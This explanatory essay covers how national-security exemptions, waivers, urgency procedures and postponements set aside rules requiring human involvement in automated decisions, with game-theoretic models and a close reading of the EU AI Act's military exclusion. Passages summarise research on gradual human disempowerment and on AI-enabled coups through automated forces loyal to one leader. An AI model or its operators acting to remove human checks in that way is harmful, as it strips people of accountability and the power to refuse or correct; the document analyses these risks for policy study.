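# National security exemptions and emergency suspensions of human-involvement rules

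## What are human-involvement rules, and how can they be set aside?

A human-involvement rule is a legal or policy requirement that a person take, review or be able to stop a decision that a machine could make alone. Legislatures have put such rules into data-protection law and, more recently, the European Union's AI Act, and defence ministries have put them into their directives on weapons. The rules are meant partly to catch errors and bias before they do harm, and partly to ensure that someone is accountable for the result. Most of them allow exceptions for national security or for emergencies that leave no time to consult anyone.

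Human-involvement rules cover decisions ranging from loans to the use of nuclear weapons. In the United Kingdom, an applicant whom software alone has refused a loan can ask for a person to review the refusal, according to *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data-protection regulator. Under the AI Act, police who identify someone by remote face recognition will ordinarily have to wait for two trained people to each confirm the match before acting on it, according to the text reprinted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). In 2024 the White House barred federal agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. *The End of the Loop*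 (2026), by the US Army lawyer DiNapoli, cites this rule.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about these rules usually describe human involvement in terms of a loop, the cycle from information to decision to action. A human *in the loop* must approve each action. A human *on the loop* watches and can intervene. When humans are *out of the loop*, nobody takes part while the system acts. DiNapoli traces this language to a 1965 review for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, which roughly divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

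The US Defense Department sorts its weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), certain guided missiles count as in-the-loop weapons even though they home in on a target by themselves, because an operator picks the target before firing. With on-the-loop weapons, operators can watch an engagement and halt it. Out-of-the-loop weapons, called autonomous weapon systems, can select and engage targets without further human action once activated.

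*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a cleaner test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If nothing happens without the person, they are a "gate" and are in the loop. If the action goes ahead anyway, they are a "switch" and are on the loop. The difference can be easy to miss because it can depend on a small design choice. Someone who must approve an action before a computer takes it is a gate, but they are only a switch if the computer acts unless they object within a limited time.

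Suppose a country installs an automated watchlist at its airports. Cameras compare each traveller with a list of names and faces, and an exit barrier turns away anyone who matches. Parliament has required that a border officer examine every match before the barrier closes. This rule is a gate, so the traveller waits if no officer is available. If parliament had required only a switch, the barrier would close after, say, sixty seconds unless an officer stepped in, and the traveller would miss the flight if no officer was there.

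A gate, which requires a person to approve each decision, is the strongest form of control and the slowest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The paper warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping as the volume of decisions grows, and recommends reserving it for high-value decisions and vulnerable people. For soldiers, even a few seconds' delay can matter. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then commanded North American air defence, told a Senate committee that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that it could decide "at the speed of relevance".

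Whether a person is in the loop can also depend on how the process is defined. DiNapoli uses the example of adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but merely on it if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. A government could make a similar argument about the watchlist by pointing out that a human being typed in the names. British data-protection guidance rules out that argument. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), neither designing a system nor feeding data into it counts as meaningful involvement in its decisions.

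### A reviewer who can change the outcome

A person can take part in a decision that the machine still effectively makes. To separate real involvement from a "token gesture", the ICO asks whether the reviewer looks at the case before the decision takes effect, has the relevant data, understands the system's limits, and has the authority to alter the result. This must be true for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. A personnel manager who reads the clocking-in records and then decides whether to warn a late employee meets the test. The British statute for police data uses the same standard. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as Parliament has since amended it, treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement".

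Working conditions matter as much as formal powers. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, adopts four conditions from earlier research. The reviewer needs a technical means to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the job. Reviewers can easily lose the freedom to overrule. In Poland's job centres, for example, local managers discouraged or forbade staff from overruling a profiling algorithm they were supposed to supervise. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists mundane remedies, including a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

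Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, use the title term for the practice of advertising a human in the loop who has no evident effect. They also identify a legal incentive for it. The automated-decision right in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation that adds a nominal human may escape the rule. In the watchlist example, the nominal human would be an officer who clicks "confirm" four hundred times an hour. The requirement would then have lapsed in practice, without a decision to drop it, an emergency or a date for its return.

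### Six ways to set a rule aside

The open, lawful ways of setting aside a rule differ in who decides, on what grounds, for how long, and under whose oversight. The table gives the typical form of each, though individual laws vary.

| Way | Who decides | What triggers it | How long it lasts | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope exclusion**: the law does not apply to a field at all | The legislature or office that writes the rule; later, often, the agency that classifies its own system | The system's field or purpose, such as defence | As long as the clause stands | A court, if someone can bring a case about the classification |
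| **Restriction**: a separate law limits the right for a stated purpose | The legislature | The stated purpose, such as border control | Until repeal, or until a court strikes it down | Courts, which test necessity and proportionality |
| **Waiver**: an official drops the requirement in a particular case | A named official | A finding about one system or one need | Until expiry or revocation | Whoever must receive notice: a superior, a budget office, the legislature |
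| **Urgency procedure**: action first, approval later | The officials on duty | No time to obtain approval beforehand | Hours or days | A judge or independent authority, afterwards |
| **Suspension**: a temporary halt to the rule | The government, by emergency decree or wartime order | War or another emergency | The term of the decree, often renewable | The legislature at renewal; courts, where they have the power |
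| **Postponement**: a later start date | The legislature | Usually a claim that people are not ready | Until the new date, which can move again | The legislature itself; there is no breach yet for a court to find |

Suppose the statute behind the airport watchlist exempts national security. The government can then move the list to its intelligence service, and the officer no longer has a duty to examine matches, even though the cameras, barriers and travellers stay the same. American civilian agencies work under a similar exemption. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025) sets safeguards for federal agencies' use of AI but does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. This exemption depends on how an agency uses the software, so the safeguards can apply to a product in one office but not in another. Dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military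 or security uses, are the hardest to classify. A watchlist that catches both tax debtors and terrorism suspects could plausibly fall inside or outside the exemption, and a traveller at the barrier has little means of finding out which.

Parliament could instead leave the watchlist inside the statute and pass a second act, under which officers need not examine matches with terrorism suspects. This restriction is narrower because the traveller keeps every other protection. It also gives a lawyer grounds for a challenge, since the state must show that it needed to drop the check and that the gain was worth the loss. The AI Act has a similar exception to its requirement that two people check face matches. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, but the article's other requirements still do, including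 the ability to override the system and to stop it. Langer and colleagues reprint both the requirement and its exception.

An official can waive a human-involvement rule by signing a document. For example, the director of the border agency might allow matches at one overcrowded airport to take effect without an officer. How worrying a waiver is depends on the procedure around it. Under the Executive Office of the President's memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a specific application after a written risk assessment. The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision, must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, must report it to the White House budget office within 30 days, and must ordinarily publish a summary. The grounds for a waiver are looser than the procedure. One is that the safeguard would itself increase risks to safety or rights. The other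 is that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which an agency under time pressure could claim in many situations.

The American military also has a waiver, but for a different requirement, the senior-level review of new autonomous weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive this review in case of "urgent military need", and the Congressional Research Service notes that a recent statute requires notifying Congress of any such waiver.

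If a bomb threat reaches the airport at three in the morning, an urgency procedure lets the police switch the watchlist to automatic at once and ask a judge to approve it the next day. The AI Act has the same structure for police who scan crowds with live face recognition. They need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, but the European Commission's *Recital 35* allows them to begin without it when urgency makes prior authorisation "effectively and objectively impossible". *Prohibited AI Practices* notes that they must then request it within 24 hours. A judge who refuses can stop the next scan, and a later review can correct a record or reopen a case, but neither can help a traveller whom the barrier turned away at four o'clock catch the flight they missed. The ICO, the British regulator, therefore uses "human involvement" for a person's part in making a decision and "human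 intervention" for a review that somebody requests later.

Suspension reaches further because it covers every airport at once. After an attack, the government might declare an emergency and halt the officer's check nationwide for ninety days, with an option to renew. Governments at war have suspended labour protections in this way, and at least one practitioner expects the same for weapons. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports that an interviewee from defence surveillance said national law, rather than any technical limit, kept humans responsible for lethal decisions, and predicted that this law would change rapidly in an active conflict.

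The least conspicuous way to set a rule aside is to postpone its start date. The EU did this in 2026 with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the law delaying them took effect six days earlier, on 27 July. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses covered. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first. The stated reasons had nothing to do with war or terrorism. The delay still frees banks and police forces from these duties for sixteen months, as an exemption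 would.

Several of these exceptions apply when a state claims that it must act quickly or that it is in danger, and a state that fears a faster rival can nearly always claim this. The competition hypothesis is the claim that human-involvement rules last only where rivals gain little by dropping them. If it is right, states will keep the rules for decisions about loans but drop them for decisions about missiles, where mistakes do the most harm.

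## Why would competition decide where these rules survive?

Human review takes time and adds to the wage bill. It can also carry a *competitive penalty*, which is what a firm or state loses to its rivals by keeping people in a task that the rivals have automated. A bank that has a clerk look at every refused loan pays for the clerk and keeps some customers waiting. A missile-defence crew that needs an officer to approve each shot may be killed before the approval comes.

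Under the competition hypothesis, every government might sincerely prefer to keep its human officers, but each would still lose ground to the first rival that removed them. It could then follow the rival or accept a weaker position. Lawmakers who foresaw this would exempt the fields where they feared rivals most, and a statute without the exemption wouldn't last. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about institutions in general in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover. They write that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will "eventually be displaced by those who do not".

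Some officials say much the same. In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He accepted that people could watch the AI but thought anyone who tried to intervene would lose too, so he saw no use for a switch or a gate in the fastest fights. Years earlier, as the Pentagon's head of acquisition, Kendall had acknowledged that the United States might be at a disadvantage because it would keep human control of lethal weapons and its adversaries might not, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Battlefield Transformations*.

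### Hockey helmets and air defence

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling, starts from a similar problem in sport. It quotes a 1969 *Newsweek* article on why ice-hockey players went bareheaded even after a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green, a Boston player. Many believed that a helmet would make them play worse and put them at a disadvantage. Yet in secret ballots players almost always favoured a rule requiring helmets, according to a column about Schelling in the Taipei Times (2005). A player could want everyone to wear a helmet without wanting to be the only one. The *Newsweek* article predicted that players would adopt helmets only out of fear of injury or because a rule required them. Both remedies have a counterpart for human-involvement rules, and simple arithmetic shows when each would work.

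In a simple model, two rival states each have an air-defence network and start with 10 points, which stand for whatever they value. A state that keeps officers in the approval chain loses 2 points because its network is slower and needs more staff. But each state gains 2 points from those officers, since an officer who recognises a false alarm prevents a war between them. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov recognised one in 1983, when a computer reported five American missiles that did not exist. If only one state automates, it can take 3 points from the other.

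If both states keep their officers, each gives up 2 but gains 2 from its own officers and 2 from the rival's, ending with 12. If both drop them, each stays at 10. If only one drops them, it gives up nothing, gains 2 from the rival's officers and takes 3 from the rival, ending with 15. The rival gives up 2, gains 2 from its own officers and loses 3, ending with 7.

A state that drops its officers goes from 12 to 15 if its rival keeps its own, and from 7 to 10 if the rival has dropped them. It gains 3 either way, so both states automate and end up with 10, although both would have preferred 12. The burden of keeping officers cancels out the benefit a state gets from them, so the 3-point gain, called the competitive penalty, comes entirely from what one side can take from the other.

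Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on such games, includes one in which a defence minister must decide whether to sign a verifiable limit on autonomous strike drones. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating, and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the limit.

A mandate adds a fine for breaking the rule. The fine must exceed 3, or 6 if the regulator catches only half of those who break it. A human-involvement rule can therefore survive fierce competition inside one country. Banks compete hard for customers, but if the regulator can fine every bank that drops the clerk, none gains by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident, because they expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall well behind and the others to hand authority to AI whatever the law requires. In the example, this would mean that the gain from dropping the clerk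 outgrows the fine.

If a state can take 30 by automating alone, a fine must exceed 30 to deter it. The state that moves first ends with 42, while the other loses more than it started with and ends with minus 20. A legislature could in principle set a fine that high within a country, but nobody can levy one between states.

### When the rule enforces itself

Fear of injury could also lead hockey players to wear helmets. Similarly, a state that removes the human takes on a private risk, *r*, such as an automated battery shooting down the state's own aircraft. If the other state keeps its officers, automating yields 15 − *r* and keeping officers yields 12. If the other state automates, the payoffs are 10 − *r* and 7. Keeping the officers is therefore the better choice in both cases, even without an inspector or treaty, once *r* exceeds 3, the amount that a state can seize.

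| Amount a lone automater can seize | Private risk | Both keep officers | One drops them (dropper, keeper) | Both drop them | Gain from dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 12 each | 15, 7 | 10 each | 3 |
| 30 | 0 | 12 each | 42, −20 | 10 each | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 each | 11, 7 | 6 each | −1 |
| 30 | 4 | 12 each | 38, −20 | 6 each | 26 |

Dropping the human generally benefits a state only if the amount it can seize is greater than the private risk plus the expected fine. A private risk of 4 is therefore enough to protect the rule when 3 is at stake, but it makes little difference when the stakes rise to 30.

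American defence policy now contains an explicit judgement about which of these quantities is larger. In a January 2026 memorandum quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, a Navy strategy repeats the trade-off under the label "Wartime Approach", which means assessing risks as if the country were already at war. Both documents are about adopting AI quickly and don't order anyone to remove officers, but a commander deciding whether to do so would have to make the same comparison. Kendall, after leaving office, put more weight on private risk. Air Force Times' *'Let the AI do it'* reported him as saying that once AI is better than a person at "deciding who to kill",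 "let the AI do it", but that one had to be confident it was better.

### What the example leaves out

The two states in the example meet only once. Real rivals face the same choice year after year, and each can threaten to automate for good if the other does. If the other carries out that threat, dropping the officers gains a state 3 extra points this year but loses it 2 in every later year, when both sides get 10 instead of 12. A state that values next year's points at 60 per cent or more of this year's does better by keeping the rule. If a rival can seize 30 points, the threshold rises to about 94 per cent, and a state that has just lost 30 may be unable to retaliate.

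Retaliation also depends on noticing what the other side has done. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union once inspected. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, but only one was illegal under the treaty, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Fujimoto and Benz think each country has good reason to insist that its *adversaries* keep human control of their forces. Both states in the example would gladly sign a treaty requiring this, but neither could check that the other was complying.

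War also destroys things, so one side rarely gains all that the other loses. Suppose a state that automates alone destroys 3 but captures only 1, at a private risk of 2. It would end with 11 instead of 12, so it has no reason to move first. But if its rival has already automated, the state ends with 7 if it keeps its officers and 8 if it drops them. This game is a Stag Hunt, which is how *GT-HarmBench* classifies the adoption of safe practices. Each state keeps the rule as long as it trusts the other to keep it, so a false rumour could be enough to end the rule.

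Rumours matter because a defence ministry never observes the 3 or the 30. It works from estimates, some of which come from companies with systems to sell. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that governments may bring AI into decisions about war because of threats that sellers have exaggerated, and that the "AI race" may be more rhetoric than reality. A state might therefore remove its officers from these decisions to keep up with a rival that has kept its own. Competition would then explain why the government believed it had to drop the rule, even though keeping it would have put the state at little disadvantage.

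### Can people stay in charge without approving each step?

The size of the penalty depends on what kind of human control a rule demands. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) examined an idea that would make it small. He considered the long-run contest between people and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much, because people can use AI too. If the assumption holds, a state that keeps its AI under human control could match a rival that does not.

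Wei Dai, another researcher, objected in the comments that people make mistakes, and that an AI that defers to them will do much worse than one that works out what the user needs and does it, especially if hostile AIs are around to exploit the errors. Christiano replied that he had a broader kind of deference in mind, such as following the instruction "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", which would let the AI choose how to make the money while the person kept control of the company.

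Both could be right about different rules. Having a person approve every action is a serious disadvantage when a rival acts in milliseconds. Having a person set the aims and keep the authority to end the operation is a much smaller one. Competition should therefore erode the approval requirement well before it threatens political control of the armed forces. Kendall's remark is a warning that the power to stop an operation may not last much longer than the approval requirement, since it is useful only if the person has time to use it.

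### Soldiers who can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that human involvement has also done much to keep governments responsive, because governments have depended on their citizens for taxes, administrative work and military service. States that live on oil revenue can be less responsive, since they need their taxpayers less and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Soldiers and police also restrain a government, because it can't antagonise them too far and individuals among them can refuse an order. Automation would weaken both restraints, and on this account, states that kept relying on people for defence would fall behind those that didn't.

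The paper recommends laws mandating human oversight of critical decisions, but describes such measures as "stopgaps". The more value a measure sacrifices, the stronger the temptation to get around it, and it is much less effective if some countries refuse to adopt it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the point about soldiers to a small group that tries to seize a state. Coup leaders have always needed other people to cooperate, and a coup can collapse when soldiers refuse to act. In their view, a human in the loop is a check on the commander as well as on the machine, because a leader with automated forces built to be loyal to him alone would no longer need that cooperation.

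A ruler may also have reasons to remove people that have nothing to do with foreign rivals, which complicates the competition hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if the government can control them, don't take bribes, build up power of their own or object on grounds of conscience. In the example, such a ruler would get a private *benefit* from dropping the human, even if there were nothing to seize from anyone. He would probably still cite a foreign rival, and outsiders would see the same waiver whatever his motive.

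*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the broader account given by Kulveit and colleagues, among others, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The competition hypothesis does not depend on that assumption, because it requires only that machines already perform some task faster than people and that a rival is willing to let them do it.

### What "matter most" can mean

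Supporters of the hypothesis often add that human-involvement rules will fail where they matter most. This can mean that they will fail in the arenas that decide who holds power, such as armies, police forces and intelligence services. Kulveit et al. and *AI-Enabled Coups* argue that these arenas matter because whoever controls an automated army can rewrite every other rule, including the one about loans.

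The claim can also mean that the rules will fail for the decisions that affect most people. Nearly all Europeans will apply for a job, and many will depend on a benefits office or end up before a court, while few will ever face an autonomous weapon. On this reading the claim looks wrong, because the law covers courts, welfare and hiring. The GDPR's right concerning solely automated decisions already applies to those with legal or similarly significant effects. The AI Act includes recruitment, public benefits and the work of judges among the high-risk uses that will need human oversight once the postponed requirements apply. If the number of people affected is what matters, legislators have covered the right decisions and left out a comparatively narrow military field.

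I think this objection defeats the slogan but barely weakens the hypothesis. Employers compete with each other, but a regulator can fine them all, and going by the example, a rule can last under those conditions. Being covered by a statute is also much weaker protection than having a reviewer who can change the outcome, as the Polish job centres showed. Still, the objection shows that only the first reading of the hypothesis is worth testing, because the statutes are enough to show that any other reading is false.

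### What would count as evidence

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested part of the argument on two hundred years of data. They found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states, and that changes in the distribution of power come before changes in adoption. This supports the claim that rivalry speeds up automation, but it doesn't show that states abandon safeguards, since a state can adopt a new machine and still keep a human involved in using it.

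Some observations would support the second step:

- A government widens an exemption after a rival automates, although nothing has changed at home.
- A rule that applies to a product in a civilian office lapses when an armed service uses the same product for the same task. This is weaker evidence, because drafters may exempt defence out of habit or for the sake of secrecy.
- A government suspends a rule in wartime and restores it once the enemy is gone. Even then, workers with enough bargaining power might have forced the restoration themselves.

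Others would count against it:

- A rule lasts for decades between armed rivals although either could gain a lot by dropping it, would run little risk of its own and need not fear a fine. Nuclear launch rules have lasted, but the private risk there is enormous.
- A government removes people from its security forces when it has no serious rival abroad.
- Rules decay just as fast in offices that compete with nobody.

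The last of these is a real possibility. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight makes people worse at overseeing. High volume leads them to rubber-stamp decisions, and people who rarely do a task themselves become worse at judging it. A benefits office could lose effective human review this way even if it had no rivals. The wish to save money could have the same result. If the officers in the example cost 4 instead of 2, a state would gain 2 by dropping them even if nobody could take anything from it.

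Surviving rules are also hard to count. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) considers AI agents that combine intelligence from many sources before a person sees the result. It argues that a final human sign-off is "little more than window-dressing" if the agents have displaced human judgement from the steps that determine the outcome. An army could keep such a sign-off for decades, and a researcher who counted it as a surviving rule would wrongly treat it as evidence against the hypothesis.

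The private-risk condition is also hard to test fairly, because whenever a rule lasts between rivals, supporters can say afterwards that the private risk must have been high. A fair test would require them to estimate what a rival could seize, and what the state would risk by automating, before checking whether the rule had lasted.

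## What does the EU AI Act exempt for military and national-security use?

Companies that sell high-risk AI in the European Union will have to design it so that people can oversee it while it runs. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, which Langer and colleagues reprint in full, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own habit of trusting it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The supplier builds some of the controls into the product and specifies others for the buyer to put in place.

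These duties put a person on the loop. Article 14 requires a person *in* the loop only for remote biometric identification, which means finding out who someone is by comparing their face, gait or voice with a database. This requirement is the two-person check on face matches, and both people need "the necessary competence, training and authority". An automated gate that only compares a traveller with her own passport photograph doesn't count, because the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classes that as verification, not identification.

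An army or intelligence service that uses the same face-matching system has none of these duties, and neither does a private contractor working for one. The Act's bans don't apply to them either.

### What the words of the exclusion cover

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets them, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". These quotations come from *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon's copy of the provision.

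*Recital 24*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the Act, shows that military use of a product can be exempt even if the product also has civilian uses, despite the word "exclusively". If a company markets a system to police forces and an army then uses it for defence, the Act covers the police's use but not the army's. The test is stricter for suppliers. A company that markets one product for both defence and policing must make it comply, and is exempt only if it markets the product purely for the excluded purposes.

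The clause also covers systems used "with or without modification", so the Act does not apply to an army's use of a commercial system, whether the army uses it as sold or retrains it and removes the stop button. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor that runs a watchlist for an intelligence service is exempt, just as the service is.

*Recital 24* brings a military system under the Act if someone uses it for policing or a civilian purpose, even temporarily, and makes that user responsible for compliance. If an army lent its cameras to the police for the weekend of a summit, the police would need to comply with the Act that weekend, using a product whose developers never had to consider Article 14.

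That may be hard to do. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights network EDRi, who thinks a check at this stage comes too late because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected their data and trained the model. It may also be hard to notice that the system has changed hands. Besliu reports that no single EU institution has the authority to track AI funded by the European Defence Fund after a project ends.

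### How national security got into the clause

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments rely on this provision for the exclusion, but the European Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, excluded only AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Slovenia added national security while it chaired the governments' negotiations in the Council. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that argues against the addition, compares the two drafts.

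In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou dates the exemption's final wording to the last stage of talks between Parliament, Council and Commission. In 2021, governments had tried to put an almost identical clause, covering both public and private bodies, into a proposed regulation on privacy in electronic communications. She describes both attempts as a response to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which had been attaching conditions to governments' claims of national security.

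This history offers little support for the competition hypothesis. Vogiatzoglou's account says the governments wanted to keep a court from overseeing their security services, and it gives foreign rivals no role. Fear of falling behind may have privately influenced the governments, but the same clause would probably have appeared without it.

### The conflict with *La Quadrature du Net*

The judgment that most annoyed governments, in 2020, came from a challenge by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, to rules that made telecoms and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. Governments argued that the rules were national-security measures and so fell outside EU law. The Court replied that a national-security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". Vogiatzoglou reads the judgment as limiting the exception to what a state does by itself, so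 that EU law applies once a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers.

Her argument against Article 2(3) follows from this. The Court confined the national-security exception to purely governmental activity, whereas the AI Act extends it to private firms. The Court's case law on this point is part of the EU's primary law, which an ordinary regulation like the AI Act cannot override. The clause is therefore arguably unlawful as applied to those firms, and a future judgment could narrow it.

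One reasonable reply is that *La Quadrature*, the 2020 case, concerned an existing privacy law that governed what the companies did with the data, and the Court stopped governments from escaping that law. With the AI Act, the EU's legislators chose not to regulate security uses, and they have no general obligation to regulate everything they could. The dispute therefore depends on whether *La Quadrature* limits what legislators may leave out of a law, or only what governments may claim once a law is in place. If it limits only those claims, the Court could uphold the clause and read "exclusively" narrowly, as it has long done with security exceptions.

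A narrow reading would still have to distinguish national security, which is excluded, from public security, which is not. The Court defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. EU law defines public security in very similar terms. The Court distinguishes the two by holding that a threat to national security differs in its nature and seriousness from the "general and permanent risk" of disturbances or serious crime.

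Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can apply the Court's distinction when designing a product. It depends on how grave and immediate a threat is at a given moment, but a supplier has to decide which rules to follow before the product goes on sale. A threat can also become less acute while the cameras stay in place. She expects national authorities to apply the distinction differently until somebody brings a case.

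### The governments' case and the critics' case

*Recital 24* gives separate reasons for exempting armed forces and intelligence services. For armed forces, it describes public international law, including the law of armed conflict, as the "more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force and other military AI. For intelligence services, it cites the Treaty, existing national rules and the "operational needs" of security work.

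The international-law argument is somewhat persuasive for the battlefield, where soldiers already have legal duties towards civilians and a product-safety regulator has little to add. It is much less persuasive for an intelligence service that runs a watchlist in peacetime. No treaty on armed conflict requires two people to confirm a face match, so the exclusion removes a specific check and leaves general duties. However, Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that military AI has its own governance, through procurement and certification standards that are "de facto mandatory".

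Operational needs are largely a matter of secrecy. Suppliers of high-risk systems must document how the systems work and show regulators the documents on request. A list of the faces that an intelligence service's software tends to miss would be valuable to a hostile state. That is a reason to restrict who sees the documents, but it does not explain why the rule that two officers must look at each match was also dropped, since a foreign government would learn almost nothing from that rule.

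The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) answers the argument that national security is the sole competence of member states. It points out that the Act sets basic standards of accuracy, robustness and security for products on a common market, and that governments could meet these while still setting their own security policies. This answer is convincing for the duty to build in a stop button, but less so for the two-person check, which would regulate how an intelligence service organises its staff.

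ECNL also thinks nobody can identify in advance a technology that will serve only national security. Its example is Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group nominally sold for that purpose and that police forces allegedly used too. It warned that governments could invoke national security to revive practices the Act bans. It proposed what amounts to a restriction instead of a scope exclusion. Security agencies would be able to depart from the rules only if they showed that each departure was strictly necessary and proportionate. EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch were among the groups that endorsed the paper. The governments instead widened the exclusion.

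### One face-matching system, four buyers

Suppose the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems have come into force, and a company sells the same face-matching software to an army, an intelligence service, a police force and a border guard. All four use it to compare recorded images with a database, not to scan crowds live.

| Buyer and use | Does the Act cover the use? | Must two people confirm a match? | Do the other oversight duties apply? |
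|---|---|---|---|
| Army, looking for known fighters near a base abroad | No | No | No |
| Intelligence service, looking for a foreign agent | No | No | No |
| Police force, looking for a burglar | Yes | Yes, unless EU or national law treats this as disproportionate | Yes |
| Border guard, looking for people on a watchlist | Yes | Yes, with the same exception | Yes |

Because the company markets its software for policing as well as defence, it must build in the means of oversight for all its customers. The army would get a stop button but would have no duty to assign a trained person to use it. Vogiatzoglou expects such companies to develop two versions, one compliant and one not, although she doubts that a separate security version would be profitable. If it isn't, the army will end up with the civilian product, and the Act's design rules will affect an institution that the Act exempts.

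The intelligence service is the hardest of the four to classify. In a hypothetical case, the service uses software to search for a man who may be planning a bombing. The software finds him, one analyst glances at the result, and the service gives his name to the police, who arrest him. If the police had run the search themselves, two officers might have had to confirm the match first. But Article 14 restricts what "the deployer" of the system does with an identification, and here the deployer is the exempt service. The man's lawyer could argue that the arrest makes the whole operation law enforcement and brings it back within the Act. The service would answer that it was protecting national security throughout, and the Court's definition, which mentions terrorism, would support that answer.

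A mistaken match is equally bad for the man whichever agency ran the search, but whether anyone had a duty to catch it can depend on the agency.

### Exceptions for police and border guards

A parliament can use the exception in the last two rows of the table without an emergency, and the Act sets no expiry date for it. Dropping the two-person check removes the only requirement in Article 14 that people confirm a result before police act on it, and leaves the police with just a way to stop the system.

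Live face recognition is subject to stricter rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists its use by police in public places among nine prohibited practices, most of which have been illegal since February 2025. Article 5 permits it for a few purposes, such as preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Police need authorisation from a judge or independent authority, which they can seek afterwards in an urgent case. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

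Even in an emergency, Article 5 prohibits anyone from taking a decision with adverse legal effects for a person solely because the live system identified them. The judge's review can come later, but an officer must still use their own judgment before making an arrest. The emergency procedure therefore preserves more human involvement than the exception for routine searches, under which a statute can permanently remove the second reviewer.

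Critics doubted early on that the permitted purposes would stay narrow. ECNL quotes a warning from the EU's data-protection authorities that, under the draft, the number of potential suspects would "almost always" be high enough to justify running the cameras continuously.

Article 46 lets a national regulator allow a high-risk system into use for a limited period before it has passed its conformity assessment, the procedure by which a supplier shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. The regulator can do this for exceptional reasons, including public security and the protection of life. In an urgent case, police or civil-protection authorities can start using the system before getting permission, provided they ask for it without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

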